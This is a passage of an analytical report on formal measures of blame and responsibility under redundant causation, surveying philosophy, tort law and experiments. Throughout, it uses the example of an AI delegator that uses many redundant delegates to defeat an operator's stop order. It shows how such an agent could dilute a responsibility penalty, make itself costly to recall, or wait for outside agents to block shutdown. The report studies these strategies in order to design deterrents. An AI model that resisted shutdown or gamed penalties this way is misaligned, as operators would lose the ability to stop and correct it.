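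The score can also rise before it drops to zero. In an example worked out for this report, a victim has 100 units of options and a vehicle takes away 20, for a score of 0.2. If others have already taken 50, taking another 20 scores 0.4, but if others have taken all 100, the vehicle scores 0. George and colleagues suggest using the score to plan actions as well as to judge them. A vehicle that planned by this score alone would have no reason to hold back once another vehicle had completely blocked the victim.

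### Blameworthiness as a change in probability

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, replace the yes-or-no test with a difference in probability. For an action a, an alternative a′ and a harm φ, let

δ = max(0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′)),

where the probabilities are those that the agent held, or should have held, before acting. The degree of blameworthiness of a relative to a′ is

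δ · (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N,

and the degree of blameworthiness of a is the highest such value over all the alternatives. Here c is the expected cost of an action to the agent, and N is a number larger than any of these costs. The second factor reduces blame when the better alternative would have cost more. In their example, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. His inaction made the whole difference to whether Tom died, so δ = 1, but few people would blame him. The choice of N is partly subjective, and a larger N gives cost less weight.

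The cost adjustment does not reduce a delegator's blameworthiness for giving orders, since giving none costs less, but it might reduce its blameworthiness for failing to recall its delegates later. If N = 1 and recalling them would cost 0.6 more than leaving them alone, the delegator's blameworthiness for leaving them alone falls to 40 per cent of δ. A delegator could arrange this in advance by making its delegates costly to recall (worked here).

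The size of δ depends on the unit of assessment. Suppose again that each of n delegates succeeds independently with probability p, and that one success is enough. If we judge a single order and take the others as given, it makes a difference only when its own delegate succeeds and the other n − 1 all fail. Its blameworthiness is therefore

p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

For p = 0.5 this gives the following figures (worked here).

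| Orders (n) | Probability of harm | Blameworthiness of each order | Sum over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.031 | 0.156 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.010 |

With ten orders, the degree of blame for each was about a hundred times as high. With λ = 10 and the same gain and cost as before, the delegator does best with ten orders, for an expected payoff of about 0.89. λ would have to exceed 6 × 10²⁷ to deter the delegator at every n.

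Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that their framework also covers sequences of actions, so their definition can be applied to the delegator's whole choice of how many orders to give, rather than to each order separately. Compared with sending no one, δ is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the full probability of the harm. Ten delegates give a blameworthiness of 0.999, and a penalty with λ at least equal to b deters the delegator however many it uses.

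### Outside co-causes and shared expectations

Even the choice to delegate, taken as a whole, has little or no blameworthiness if the harm would probably have happened anyway. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, six people die if an agent leaves a lever alone. If the agent pulls it, five still die and the sixth dies with probability 0.2. Leaving the lever alone has a blameworthiness of 0 for the five deaths and, ignoring costs, 0.8 for the sixth.

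Suppose outside agents might also keep the process running, and let f be the probability that they all fail. The delegator's choice matters only in that case, so the delegator's blameworthiness is f · (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ). With five outside agents, each with an even chance of success, f is 1/32, and with a single reliable one it is 0.

If the delegator wants only the harm, this is not a problem, because its blameworthiness equals the amount by which it makes the harm more likely. The problem again arises when an agent profits from its own part in the conduct, and it is worse than under the degree of responsibility. If the delegator earns 1 from its part, a single reliable outside agent brings its penalty to 0 and leaves it a profit of 0.99 at any λ.

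If everyone involved is in this position, nobody is very blameworthy. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a group of fishermen whose stocks collapse if more than a couple of them overfish. Suppose there are ten, the stocks collapse if at least three overfish, and each fisherman expects each of the others to do so with probability 0.9, independently. His own choice matters only if exactly two of the other nine overfish, which has a probability of about 0.000003 (calculated for this report). An equal share of the blame would be 0.1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this "somewhat disconcerting". They note that the group, judged as a single agent, has a blameworthiness close to 1, and leave open how to divide it among the members.

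Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, regards the result as unacceptable. If each of two assassins is certain that the other will shoot, neither shot changes the probability of the victim's death, so neither assassin is responsible under a definition based only on that change. In Beckers's definition, an agent whose action caused the harm is responsible if another action would have made the harm less likely. Beckers adds that such an agent is also responsible if another action would have left the harm equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it. Beckers defines "cause" with a version of the NESS test, under which each of two sufficient shots is a cause. Both assassins are then responsible, since either could have held fire.

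Beckers gives priority to the probability that the harm occurs, because an agent can sometimes reduce its chance of causing a harm by making the harm certain. In the example, a bomb has two switches, and the second assassin thinks there is a probability of 0.6 that the first will turn on switch 1, which is enough to set it off. Turning on switch 2 guarantees the explosion. Because of the wiring, his choice would be a cause of the explosion with probability 0.4 if he turns switch 2 on and 0.6 if he leaves it off, so an agent that tried only to avoid causing harm would turn it on.

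The graded version of Beckers's definition calculates the degree of responsibility as the increase in the probability of the harm plus α times any increase in the probability of causing it, where α is a weight that the user chooses. One order to a reliable delegate has a degree of 1 + α. With two or more separate orders, the first term is zero and each order has a degree of α (worked here). Adding a second order therefore lowers the degree, but adding more does not lower it further, so a penalty with λα greater than b deters the delegator at every n.

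### Responsibility gaps and diffusion

A responsibility gap exists when an avoidable harm occurs and no individual is responsible for it. The computer scientist Pavel Naumov and several co-authors have studied which decision procedures leave such gaps, using a stricter reading of "could have done otherwise". *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) defines an agent as responsible for a harm only if it had a strategy that would have prevented the harm no matter what the other agents did.

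Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, illustrate this with a variation on Halpern's polluters, in which 15 kilograms of pollutant kill the fish in a river:

- If factory A has 20 kilograms, factory B has 10 and both dump them, only A is responsible. A could have saved the fish by holding back, and B could not.
- If each has 10 kilograms and both dump them, both are responsible, because either could have saved the fish. Naumov and his co-authors call this diffusion of responsibility and usually count it as a fault, since each party can blame the other.
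- If each has 20 kilograms and they decide at the same time, neither can guarantee that the fish survive. Whoever pollutes, nobody is responsible.

Redundant causes thus produce a gap rather than the diffusion that necessary links produce. The gap is wider under the stricter reading than under the but-for test. If only A dumps its 20 kilograms, its action is critical, but A is still not responsible on the stricter reading, because B might have polluted too. The same happens with the stop order when all n delegates decide at the same time and m are enough to defeat it. A delegate can guarantee that the process stops only if the other n − 1 are too few to keep it running, so n must equal m. One spare delegate therefore puts every harm in the gap, even if the spare complies (worked here).

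Making the agents decide in turn, with each seeing the earlier decisions, can narrow the gap. Traffic rules do this when they settle which driver must give way. If B decides after A and sees that A has held back, B can guarantee that the fish survive, so B is responsible if it pollutes. But if A pollutes, the gap remains. With n redundant delegates acting in turn, a delegate is responsible only if it is the last and all the others have complied. For five delegates, 30 of the 31 combinations of actions that keep the process running leave nobody responsible (calculated for this report).

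Clemency for death row prisoners has the same structure in many US states, where a board and the governor must both support a petition. If the board refuses, the governor cannot save the prisoner. The board could not have saved the prisoner alone either, because the governor might have refused. Jiang and Naumov note that having the governor decide first does not help.

### Responsibility for the absence of a responsible party

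*Higher-Order Responsibility* develops an answer to this problem. If a paper submitted to a conference gets no review, the assigned reviewer is responsible. If nobody was assigned, no reviewer is responsible, but the chair who should have assigned one is responsible for the fact that no reviewer is. Jiang and Naumov call the chair's responsibility second-order responsibility.

To define the orders of responsibility, let G₁ be the set of harmful combinations of actions in which no agent is responsible in the ordinary, first-order sense. An agent is second-order responsible for a combination in G₁ if, given the moves before its own, it could have guaranteed a result outside G₁. The combinations in G₁ with no second-order responsible agent make up G₂, the second-order gap. Third-order responsibility is defined the same way, with G₂ in place of G₁, and so on.

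Suppose three factories, A, B and C, each have 20 kilograms and decide in that order. If only C pollutes, C is first-order responsible. If A holds back and B pollutes, B is second-order responsible, because if B had held back too, C would have been responsible for any harm. If A pollutes, neither B nor C can change the outcome, but A is third-order responsible, because if it had held back, B or C would have been responsible at some order.

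Jiang and Naumov prove that if n agents each act once in a fixed sequence, and some combination of actions avoids the harm, then someone is responsible at order n or lower. Some cases need fewer than n orders. For example, two are enough if A has 20 kilograms and B and C have 10 each.

Checking whether a given number of orders closes the gap is hard if the procedure is written as a compact logical formula. Jiang and Naumov prove that the problem for order d is Π₂d₊₁-complete, so it is as hard as deciding whether a statement with 2d + 1 alternating blocks of "for all" and "there exists", starting with "for all", is true. Each additional order adds two blocks, and no polynomial-time method exists even for d = 1 unless P = NP. If the whole decision tree is written out, checking takes time polynomial in the tree's size, but the tree can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

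The approach has two weaknesses when applied to redundant delegates. The first is that it gives an order of responsibility rather than a degree, so the designers must decide how much to penalise each order. If delegate i is the first of n redundant delegates to keep the process running, it alone is responsible, at order n − i + 1 (this report's calculation). If twenty delegates all act, the first is responsible at order 20 and the others are not responsible. If the penalty for responsibility at order d is λ/d, the first delegate's penalty is λ/20, the same dilution as under Chockler and Halpern's measure. A full penalty at every order avoids this, since whichever delegate acts first receives all of it.

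The second weakness is that Jiang and Naumov assume the agents decide one after another. If redundant delegates decide simultaneously, no delegate can guarantee that the result falls outside the gap, because another might act regardless of what that delegate does. Then nobody is responsible at any order (worked here).

### Procedures without gaps or diffusion

One can also try to choose a procedure in which the problem never arises. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) consider procedures that end in Yes or No. They call an agent a dictator at some point in the procedure if, from there, it can guarantee whichever result it chooses. A procedure is an elected dictatorship if every possible course of events includes a point at which someone is a dictator, though not necessarily the same agent each time. Naumov and Tao prove that when everyone can see all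 the earlier moves, a procedure has no responsibility gap if and only if it is an elected dictatorship.

*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) proves that if agents act one at a time and see all the earlier moves, any procedure that avoids diffusion, meaning it never leaves two agents responsible for the same outcome, is an elected dictatorship. With only two agents, one of them must be a dictator from the start. However, an elected dictatorship can still have diffusion. Under the US Constitution, Congress is a dictator in this sense, because it can reject a bill or pass it over the President's veto. But if the President vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for its failure.

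For Yes-or-No decisions, the two theorems together imply that a procedure without diffusion also has no gap, so every outcome has exactly one responsible agent. This result does not extend to secret ballots. A majority vote by paper ballot has neither a dictator nor diffusion, but in a committee of three it leaves no member responsible.

The condition for having no gap is also stricter than necessary for the stop order, because it requires a responsible agent for both Yes and No. If only one outcome is harmful, it is enough that someone could have prevented that outcome. Naumov and Tao's example of the two-person rule for launching nuclear missiles meets this weaker condition. The President and both officers are each responsible for a launch, since any of them could have prevented it, but nobody is responsible if there is no launch.

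Avoiding diffusion requires that one agent have sole control at some point, and that nobody else have an independent power to prevent the same outcome. If an operator and an agent are the only two parties to a decision, one of them must be able to settle it alone. A second safeguard against a harm, controlled by a different party, would count as a defect, because both parties would be responsible if the harm occurred.

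Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, take the opposite view of diffusion. They define k-oversight as the requirement that at least k agents be responsible for every harmful outcome, so that two-oversight protects against one rogue agent. They prove that if there is an assignment of the decisions to agents that achieves k-oversight, there is also one that uses just k agents. A polynomial-time algorithm finds such an assignment or shows that none exists.

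Their examples also show that whether anyone is responsible can depend on who controls which decisions. Three factories act in turn, and each must dump its waste into one of two lakes. The fish in a lake die if it receives two loads. When the factories are independent, some courses of events leave nobody responsible. This gap disappears if one company controls the second and third factories, because it can always save the fish, but remains if the company controls the first and second instead.

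### The agent that designs the procedure

A delegator partly designs the procedure, because it chooses how many delegates to use and what each can do. Naumov and Tao give the example of a dean who can decide a question alone or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by paper ballot. No committee member is responsible for the result, because none could have guaranteed a different one. The dean is responsible for every result, including the committee's, because delegating is a move in the procedure and the dean could have guaranteed either answer before making it. Similarly, a delegator that could have let the process stop by giving no orders is fully responsible, however many delegates it uses.

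Higher-order responsibility can also apply to a designer that never had this much control. Suppose a designer can appoint either one delegate or five redundant ones, who act in turn and each decide whether to obey the stop order. The designer cannot guarantee that the process stops, so it is not first-order responsible. But if it had appointed only one delegate, that delegate would have been responsible for any harm. The designer is therefore second-order responsible whenever the five leave a first-order gap, and the same is true if it appoints fifty (worked example here).

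Both results depend on treating the design as a move in the procedure. An analysis that begins once the delegates are in place leaves out the dean and the designer. Mohsen and Naumov's algorithm helps someone who wants every harm to have a responsible agent, but in their model, likewise, no one can be responsible for the decision about how to assign control. A delegator who makes that decision could choose an assignment that leaves no one responsible for some harm.

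Outside co-causes limit both answers even when the model includes the delegator's choice. If an outside agent could still keep the process running after the delegator moves, the delegator cannot guarantee that the process stops, so it is not first-order responsible, whether or not the outside agent acts. If the delegator moves first, it is second-order responsible, like factory A when each of two factories has 20 kilograms. If the outside agent has already acted, the delegator is not responsible at any order, so it has a reason to wait until someone else has defeated the stop order.

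## Whether a redundant cause deserves less blame

If a delegator keeps a process running through twenty redundant delegates, each of its orders has a degree of responsibility of 1/20, and under some measures the delegator has no responsibility at all. These low figures make a responsibility penalty ineffective, but they could still be correct, because an action may deserve less blame if the harm would have happened without it.

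The argument for this view has two premises:

1. An agent is responsible for an outcome only to the extent that its action made a difference to whether the outcome occurred.
2. A redundant cause made no difference, or less of a difference than it would have made alone.

If both are true, an agent whose action was a redundant cause has either no responsibility for the outcome or less than it would have had if it had acted alone. The but-for test gives the first conclusion, and the degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), gives the second.

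A well-known example supports the first premise. John is walking along a beach when he sees a child drowning. He believes that he could easily rescue her, but decides not to bother. Unknown to him, sharks in the water would have stopped him from reaching her. John deserves blame for not trying, but it seems wrong to hold him responsible for her death, since she would have died whatever he did.

### Two simultaneous shooters

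In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) tests the argument on two men, X and Y, who shoot a victim at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Parfit accepts the second premise in its strongest form. He says that, for moral purposes, an act harms someone only if that person would have been better off had the agent acted otherwise. Because Y also shot, the victim would have died without X's shot, so X did not harm him. By the same reasoning, neither did Y.

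If the only effects that can make an act wrong are its own, then X and Y did nothing wrong. Parfit calls this conclusion absurd and blames the second of his "five mistakes in moral mathematics", an assumption close to the first premise. He replaces it with the principle that an act that harms no one may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

One could instead reject the second premise by describing the outcome in more detail. Without X's shot, the victim would have died a slightly different death, so the shot made a difference. In his unfinished draft *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) replies that this difference is morally irrelevant, because killing is wrong only if it shortens the victim's life, and neither shot did. The same reply works for the stop order. A process may leave different traces when thirty-two delegates keep it running than when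 thirty-one do, but the operator wanted it to stop, and it keeps running in both cases.

The legal theorist Michael Moore thinks that actions can make people responsible for an overdetermined harm but that omissions cannot, because omissions are not causes. Carolina Sartorio argues in *Two Wrongs Do Not Make a Right* (2012) that omissions can make people responsible in these cases too. If Moore were right, a delegator might escape responsibility by redesigning the process. Suppose a process keeps running if at least one of two delegates sends a signal, and both do. Each delegate can then be responsible. Now suppose the process keeps running unless both delegates shut it down, and neither does. Each omission was enough to keep the process running, just as each signal was, but on Moore's view neither delegate is responsible.

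### Many imperceptible harms

In another of Parfit's examples, the Harmless Torturers, a thousand torturers have a thousand victims. Each torturer used to inflict severe pain on one victim by turning a switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. Now each presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

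Each press of the button, unlike each of the two shots, is not physically redundant, because every machine would be one step lower without it. Whether the second premise applies depends on whether pain can become worse by an amount too small to notice. Parfit believes it can. If he is right, each torturer adds a tiny amount of pain for each of a thousand victims, and the total equals what he used to inflict on one. Each torturer then makes a large difference, and the argument for reduced blame fails. If pain cannot become imperceptibly worse, no torturer makes anyone's pain worse, and the severe pain is overdetermined, like the victim's death in the shooting.

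Parfit tries to separate these explanations by imagining a torturer who turns up alone. The victims are already in pain from natural causes, about as much as five hundred turns of the switch would produce. The torturer presses his button once, with the same effect as on any other day, but no group is acting with him. Parfit is inclined to think that the torturer acts wrongly, but many people disagree, so in 1984 he preferred to base his argument on what the torturers do together.

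A measure of individual effects can capture harms that accumulate, but it completely misses redundant harms. If each of a thousand delegates delays a shutdown by a millisecond, their individual effects add up to the full delay of one second. If any one of a thousand delegates can prevent the shutdown and all of them act to prevent it, the effect of each one, given what the others do, is zero, and so is the sum (worked here).

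### Parfit's conditions and the objections to them

The appeal to sets of acts needs a rule for whose acts to include. If X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, the victim would have lived, but Fred Astaire had no part in the killing. Under Parfit's rule, the people who together harm someone are the smallest group that would have prevented the harm if every member had acted differently.

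He illustrates the rule with a victim whom X tricks into drinking a poison that kills slowly and painfully. Before it takes effect, Y kills the victim painlessly. If Y would have killed him even without the poison, he would have survived only if both X and Y had acted differently, so they harm him together. In another version, Y kills the dying man as an unavoidable side effect of saving someone else, and would not have done so if X had not poisoned him. X alone is then the smallest group that could have saved him by acting differently, and Y has done nothing wrong.

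For harms like the torturers', Parfit lists further conditions under which each member of a group acts wrongly by taking part. Each member could act in a way that would cause suffering if enough of them did so, and the most suffering if all of them did. Each also knows this and believes that enough of them will act.

In the stop order, if n delegates keep the process running and m would have been enough, the smallest groups that could have stopped it by withdrawing together have n − m + 1 members. By this report's own derivation, these groups are also the joint causes under the modified definition of causation. Parfit asks only whether an agent belongs to such a group, whereas the degree of responsibility is one divided by the group's size. Both approaches identify the two shooters as such a group, but only the second gives each man a degree of responsibility of one half.

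One difficulty with Parfit's rule is that there may be no single smallest group. In one of his examples, five people stand on a platform to raise a lift full of trapped miners, though four would be heavy enough. The rescue would have failed if any two had stayed away, so each of the ten possible pairs is a smallest group. Parfit admits that the rule needs an addition for such cases. It might be enough to require that an agent belong to at least one of the smallest groups, as all five rescuers do.

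The rule also excuses people who obey orders (worked here). If a delegator could have stopped the harm by giving no orders, the smallest group is the delegator alone. This helps prevent dilution, since the number of orders makes no difference. But the delegates are not in the group, and since none of them harmed anyone individually, the principle about sets of acts gives no reason to call their conduct wrong. If an officer ordered an execution, for example, the rule would excuse the whole firing squad.

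Parfit's treatment of benefits creates a further problem. He says that nobody has a moral reason to join a group that does some good if the group is already large enough. For example, someone who arrives with a pint of water for thirsty men need not add it to a full cart. Under a parallel rule for harms, nobody would have a moral reason to stay out of a group that is already large enough to do the harm. Each shooter who knew that the other would fire could then use this rule as an excuse. Parfit does not propose this rule, but he needs a reason for treating harms differently.

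Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, objects that Parfit assumes there is an easy, practical way to ascribe responsibility for individual acts from the total effects of a set. This objection is especially relevant to a responsibility penalty because the penalty requires a numerical measure of responsibility, while "wrong as one of a set" establishes only whether each act is wrong.

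By 1988 Parfit had abandoned the appeal to sets himself. His draft distinguishes what would be right if the agent knew all the facts, which he calls objective rightness, from what is right given what the agent has reason to believe. He now says that the two shooters together acted wrongly in the objective sense, but that neither did so individually. Blame depends on the other sense, and there the details matter:

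- **Coincidence.** Neither man knew about the other. Each had reason to believe that his shot would kill, so each acted wrongly, and Parfit sees no injustice in punishing each as much as a successful murderer.
- **Collusion.** Each shot only because they had agreed that both would. When they made the agreement, nothing was overdetermined yet. By agreeing, each made it likely that the other would shoot, and this was wrong.
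- **Certainty without collusion.** Each was sure that the other would shoot, whatever he did himself. Blame then depends on why he shot. One motive that Parfit mentions is a wish to shield each other from responsibility for the killing.

The last case is the hardest for Parfit's new view, because neither man expects to make any difference. Parfit argues that each should hold fire if there is any chance that the other will too, since doing so cannot make the outcome worse and might make it better. This argument is weaker when holding back means giving something up. Suppose five outside agents each have an even chance of keeping the process running. A delegator's order to a reliable delegate then changes the outcome only if all five fail, which has a probability of 1/32. On expected effects alone, the order is wrong only if the harm is more than 32 times as large as the delegator's gain (worked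 here).

### Whether blame comes in shares

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in a 1985 article that how responsible someone is for an outcome depends on that person's own relation to it. If a second killer joins in, the first is as responsible as before, and the total responsibility increases. People often speak as if each outcome came with a fixed amount of responsibility, so that a second shooter would take half of the first one's blame. Zimmerman rejected this idea, which is now called the "pie fallacy". Parfit agrees that there is no "fixed quantity of blame, to be shared out", and says that his two murderers each deserve more than half the blame of a single one.

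Sverdlik describes a similar view of groups that cooperate. If four people push a car and wreck it, each is responsible for its destruction. Denying this would mean saying that each is responsible for only part of the outcome, which is hard to make sense of when the outcome is a process that either stops or keeps running.

Parfit's rescue examples show how shares can also lead to bad decisions. Four people are enough to save a hundred miners, and four others are already available. A fifth person could join them or save ten other people alone. If the fifth person joins, their equal share of the benefit is twenty lives, more than the ten they could save alone, but those ten people die needlessly. Using the degree of responsibility to divide the benefit leads to the same bad decision. Each of five rescuers has degree 1/2, so the fifth would claim fifty lives (worked here). People still reason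 in shares, as *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) points out. In its example, two people save two lives that neither could have saved alone, and the post argues that each should count their own action as saving two lives, not one.

Chockler and Halpern's formula lowers one agent's degree of responsibility because of what others did, which conflicts with Zimmerman's view if we read that degree as moral responsibility. The formula does not divide a fixed total, however, since the sum of the agents' degrees varies from case to case.

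Opponents of shares do not agree on every case either. Bernstein, in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, compares two independent assassins who each fire a sufficient shot with two who fire at an unusually hardy victim, whom only both bullets together can kill. The assassins have the same intentions in both cases and do not know about each other or the victim's hardiness. Bernstein assumes that moral responsibility is proportionate to causal contribution, and finds two conflicting ways to measure the contribution:

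- **Production.** If causing is a matter of supplying what brings about the effect, each sufficient shot fully causes the death, while each shot at the hardy victim supplies only part of what it takes.
- **Dependence.** If causing is a matter of the effect depending on the cause, each shot at the hardy victim contributes more, because he would have survived without it. Bernstein also mentions a hundred assassins who each press a button that is enough to kill, a case in which many people feel that the sheer number lowers each one's responsibility.

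The positions on one assassin's responsibility then look like this:

| View | Acts alone | Two shots, each sufficient | Two shots, both necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Zimmerman | Full | Full | Full |
| Causation as production | Full | Full | Partial |
| Causation as dependence | Full | Reduced | Full |

Zimmerman gives the same answer in all three cases because every cause depends on other conditions. A bullet kills only if the victim is not wearing a bulletproof vest, and Zimmerman sees no reason to treat a second bullet differently from a missing vest. One may reply that a missing vest is part of the normal background, whereas a stranger's bullet is a cause in its own right.

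Bernstein argues that no leading theory of causation fully captures the sense of "more of a cause" that matters morally, and does not choose between production and dependence. Measuring causation by transferred energy fails because a soldier who dances on a launch button is no more responsible than one who presses it. The plain counterfactual test has no degrees. Causal models do better, but Bernstein thinks this is largely because people use their judgements about what is normal or expected to choose the variables. If so, a degree of responsibility from such a model cannot settle how much blame a redundant cause deserves, because the modeller may have already assumed an answer.

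### When one agent arranges the redundancy

Most of these examples involve separate agents who don't control each other's actions. For each assassin, the victim's hardiness and the other assassin's shot are matters of luck. Bernstein calls it "proportionality luck" when circumstances outside an agent's control raise or lower its proportion of responsibility. A delegator that chooses to use twenty delegates isn't subject to this luck, because it decided how redundant each order would be.

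John's case therefore no longer supports the argument. Suppose John had released the sharks himself that morning so that nobody could later blame him for staying on the beach. By the time he saw the child, he could no longer save her. But he could have saved her by leaving the sharks alone and then swimming out to her, so his conduct over the whole day made a difference to whether she died.

*The Impure Non-Identity Problem* (Tomlin, 2022) notes that puzzles of moral mathematics arise for one individual's course of action as well as for groups. The individual case needs no theory of how several people harm someone together. Nobody would cut a murderer's blame to a twentieth because he fired twenty fatal shots. The second premise is true of each shot but false of his decision to open fire. The same is true of a delegator that gives twenty redundant orders when it could have given none.

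The delegator's culpability also depends on what it knew and intended. On what Parfit calls the Causal View, blame depends partly on how much harm an agent caused, so we would have to decide whether each shooter killed the victim. On the Kantian View, which he accepts, blame depends only on what the agent intended and tried to do. The two views give the same answer for an agent that knows exactly what its actions will cause. A delegator that sets up twenty reliable delegates to defeat a stop order intends the harm and causes it, and its wish to keep its measured responsibility low doesn't excuse it.

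The degree of 1/20 therefore correctly measures how far each order was from being critical, but it does not measure the delegator's blame. Reduced blame is easier to justify when the redundancy comes from outside causes, because the delegator then could not have prevented the harm. Even then, Zimmerman would hold the delegator fully responsible if its own action was sufficient to cause the harm, and Parfit would ask what it expected and why it took part.

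### Concurrent causes in the law

Chockler and Halpern concede that their measure often departs from American tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongful injuries. They report a standard principle that a defendant's responsibility does not decrease just because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. Suppose Suzy's and Billy's rocks simultaneously hit Ned's $100 bottle. Each throw has degree 1/2, but under this principle neither thrower's liability would fall to $50 just because the other also hit the bottle. Chockler and Halpern add that a court would probably hold Billy partly responsible even if Suzy's rock arrived first, although the degree of his throw would then be 0.

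The leading American case on multiple sufficient causes is *Kingston v. Chicago & North Western Railway*, which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided in 1927. Sparks from a locomotive started one fire, which merged with another of unknown origin and destroyed Kingston's property. Either fire alone would have destroyed it. The court held the railway liable for the entire loss. It reasoned that if each of two wrongdoers could use the other's wrong as a defence, both would escape liability and the innocent owner would bear the loss.

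However, the court would have excused the railway if it had proved that its fire merged with one of natural origin, such as lightning. The exception makes some sense if the aim is compensation, since lightning would have left the owner with the same loss and nobody to sue. It is harder to defend as a judgement of blame. Parfit says in his 1988 draft that it cannot matter morally whether we act alongside other people or alongside nature. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, drops the exception. Under its rule, an act that would have produced the harm at the same time on its own counts as a factual cause, even if the other cause was innocent.

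After a court finds several defendants liable, it must decide how much the injured person can collect from each. Under joint and several liability, Ned can recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money. Suzy may then claim a contribution from Billy, so she, rather than Ned, bears the risk that Billy cannot pay. Under proportionate liability, which many US states have adopted for at least some claims, each defendant owes only a share. Here there is a fixed total to divide, because Ned lost only $100.

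Proportionate liability can bring dilution back. Suppose a wrongdoer sets up nineteen others who have no money, and a court treats all twenty as separate defendants with equal shares. The wrongdoer pays $5 of Ned's $100 loss, and Ned bears the other $95. Under joint and several liability, the wrongdoer pays the full $100 however many others there are (calculated for this report).

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters negligently fired in the direction of a third, Summers, and a pellet injured his eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it had come from. Only one shot caused the injury, so the case involved uncertainty about the cause, as in a firing squad with one live bullet, rather than strict overdetermination. Each hunter's degree of blame would have been 1/2 if the two shots were equally likely to have hit him. The Supreme Court of California instead required each hunter to prove that he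 was not the cause, and held both liable for the whole injury because neither could.

Chockler and Halpern give an example of compensation based on their degree of blame. A farmer's insecticide raises a neighbour's risk of catching a cold from 20 to 30 per cent. The neighbour catches one, at a cost of $300. The probability that the spraying was responsible is 1/3, so the farmer's degree of blame is 1/3 and he would owe $100. Under the usual civil standard, which requires a claim to be more likely true than not, the neighbour would get nothing. A court that does not divide responsibility can therefore award less than the degree of blame implies, as well as more.

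A court can give each of two murderers a full sentence, because criminal punishment has no fixed total to divide. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, whom Parfit quotes, go further and argue that an act intended to shorten life and normally sufficient to kill should count as murder even if it failed only because another cause of death took its place.

The law also covers people who get others to commit the crime. *Against Accomplice Liability* (Kaiserman, 2021) opposes this form of liability but quotes the 1861 English statute that established it in its current form. Under the statute, anyone who procures an offence can be tried and punished as a principal offender. The statute does not reduce liability for someone who procures more offenders than the crime required.

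But the connection can break if the other person acts on their own decision. In Blomberg's example, Stringer wants Mouzone dead, so he tells Omar that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, correctly predicting that Omar will take revenge. Stringer would not be liable in any legal system Blomberg knows of, because Omar's free and intentional act breaks the link between Stringer and the death. A delegator that orders twenty delegates to keep a process running is like someone who procures a crime, but one that only gives twenty independent agents a reason to keep it running is closer to Stringer.

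## How people judge and exploit shared causation

Psychologists have tested whether people's judgements of responsibility follow a graded measure like Chockler and Halpern's. Economists have tested whether people behave worse when others might cause the same harm anyway, or when they can leave the harmful decision to someone else. If they do, people already respond to diluted responsibility as a penalised delegator might.

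### Judgements in team games

Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010), in *Spreading the blame*, ran the first experimental test of the degree of responsibility. Each of 69 participants played ten rounds of a game on a team with three computer players. In each round, the participant had 12 seconds to count the triangles in a complicated diagram. The participant then saw every player's error and whether the team had won, and rated each player's responsibility for the result from 0 to 10.

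Participants played under one of three rules. The team won under the first rule if the four errors added up to 6 or less, under the second if every player came within 2 of the correct answer, and under the third if at least one player was exactly right. Two errors greater than 2 therefore overdetermine a loss under the second rule, and two correct answers overdetermine a win under the third.

Gerstenberg and Lagnado compared the ratings with three models. One matches responsibility to the size of each player's error, another applies the but-for test, and the third uses the degree of responsibility, multiplied by 10 to fit the scale. For a loss under the second rule, they give this example:

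| Player | Error | Matching | But-for test | Degree of responsibility × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Toby | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Mark | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kathy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The degree of responsibility fitted participants' ratings best, with a median correlation of 0.61, against 0.46 for the but-for test and 0.42 for matching. It was the best model for 52 of the 69 participants, and matching was best for the other 17. Still, a correlation of 0.61 leaves much of the variation in ratings unexplained. Participants also paid attention to the size of an error when it had no effect on the result, so John would tend to get more blame than Toby.

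People don't seem to divide a fixed amount of blame equally among everyone who failed. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) describes an earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which a team of four wins if C and D both succeed and at least one of A and B does too. Suppose that three players fail, including A, and the team loses. If only C succeeded, D has to change before A becomes critical, so A's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If only B succeeded, then B, C and D all have to change, so A's degree is 1/4 (calculated here). Equal division would give A a third of the blame in both cases, but participants blamed A more in the first.

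### Importance before the outcome

In the main experiment of their 2013 paper, Lagnado and colleagues asked 40 online participants to rate how important player A was to the team's result before anyone had played, and later how responsible A was for results that had already happened. They call the first quantity "criticality", but this report has used "critical" in a different sense, so we call it "prior importance". A simple rule closely matched the prior importance ratings (r = 0.97). Under this rule, a player whose success the team needs has a prior importance of 1, and players who can stand in for each other divide that value equally.

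A's degree of responsibility and prior importance both affected how responsible people judged A to be, on a scale from 0 to 100. With prior importance held constant, A's average rating was 48 when two other players would have had to change to make A critical, 58 when one would, and 82 or 90 when A was already critical. With the degree of responsibility held at 1/2, the rating was 25 when A's prior importance was low and 66 when it was high.

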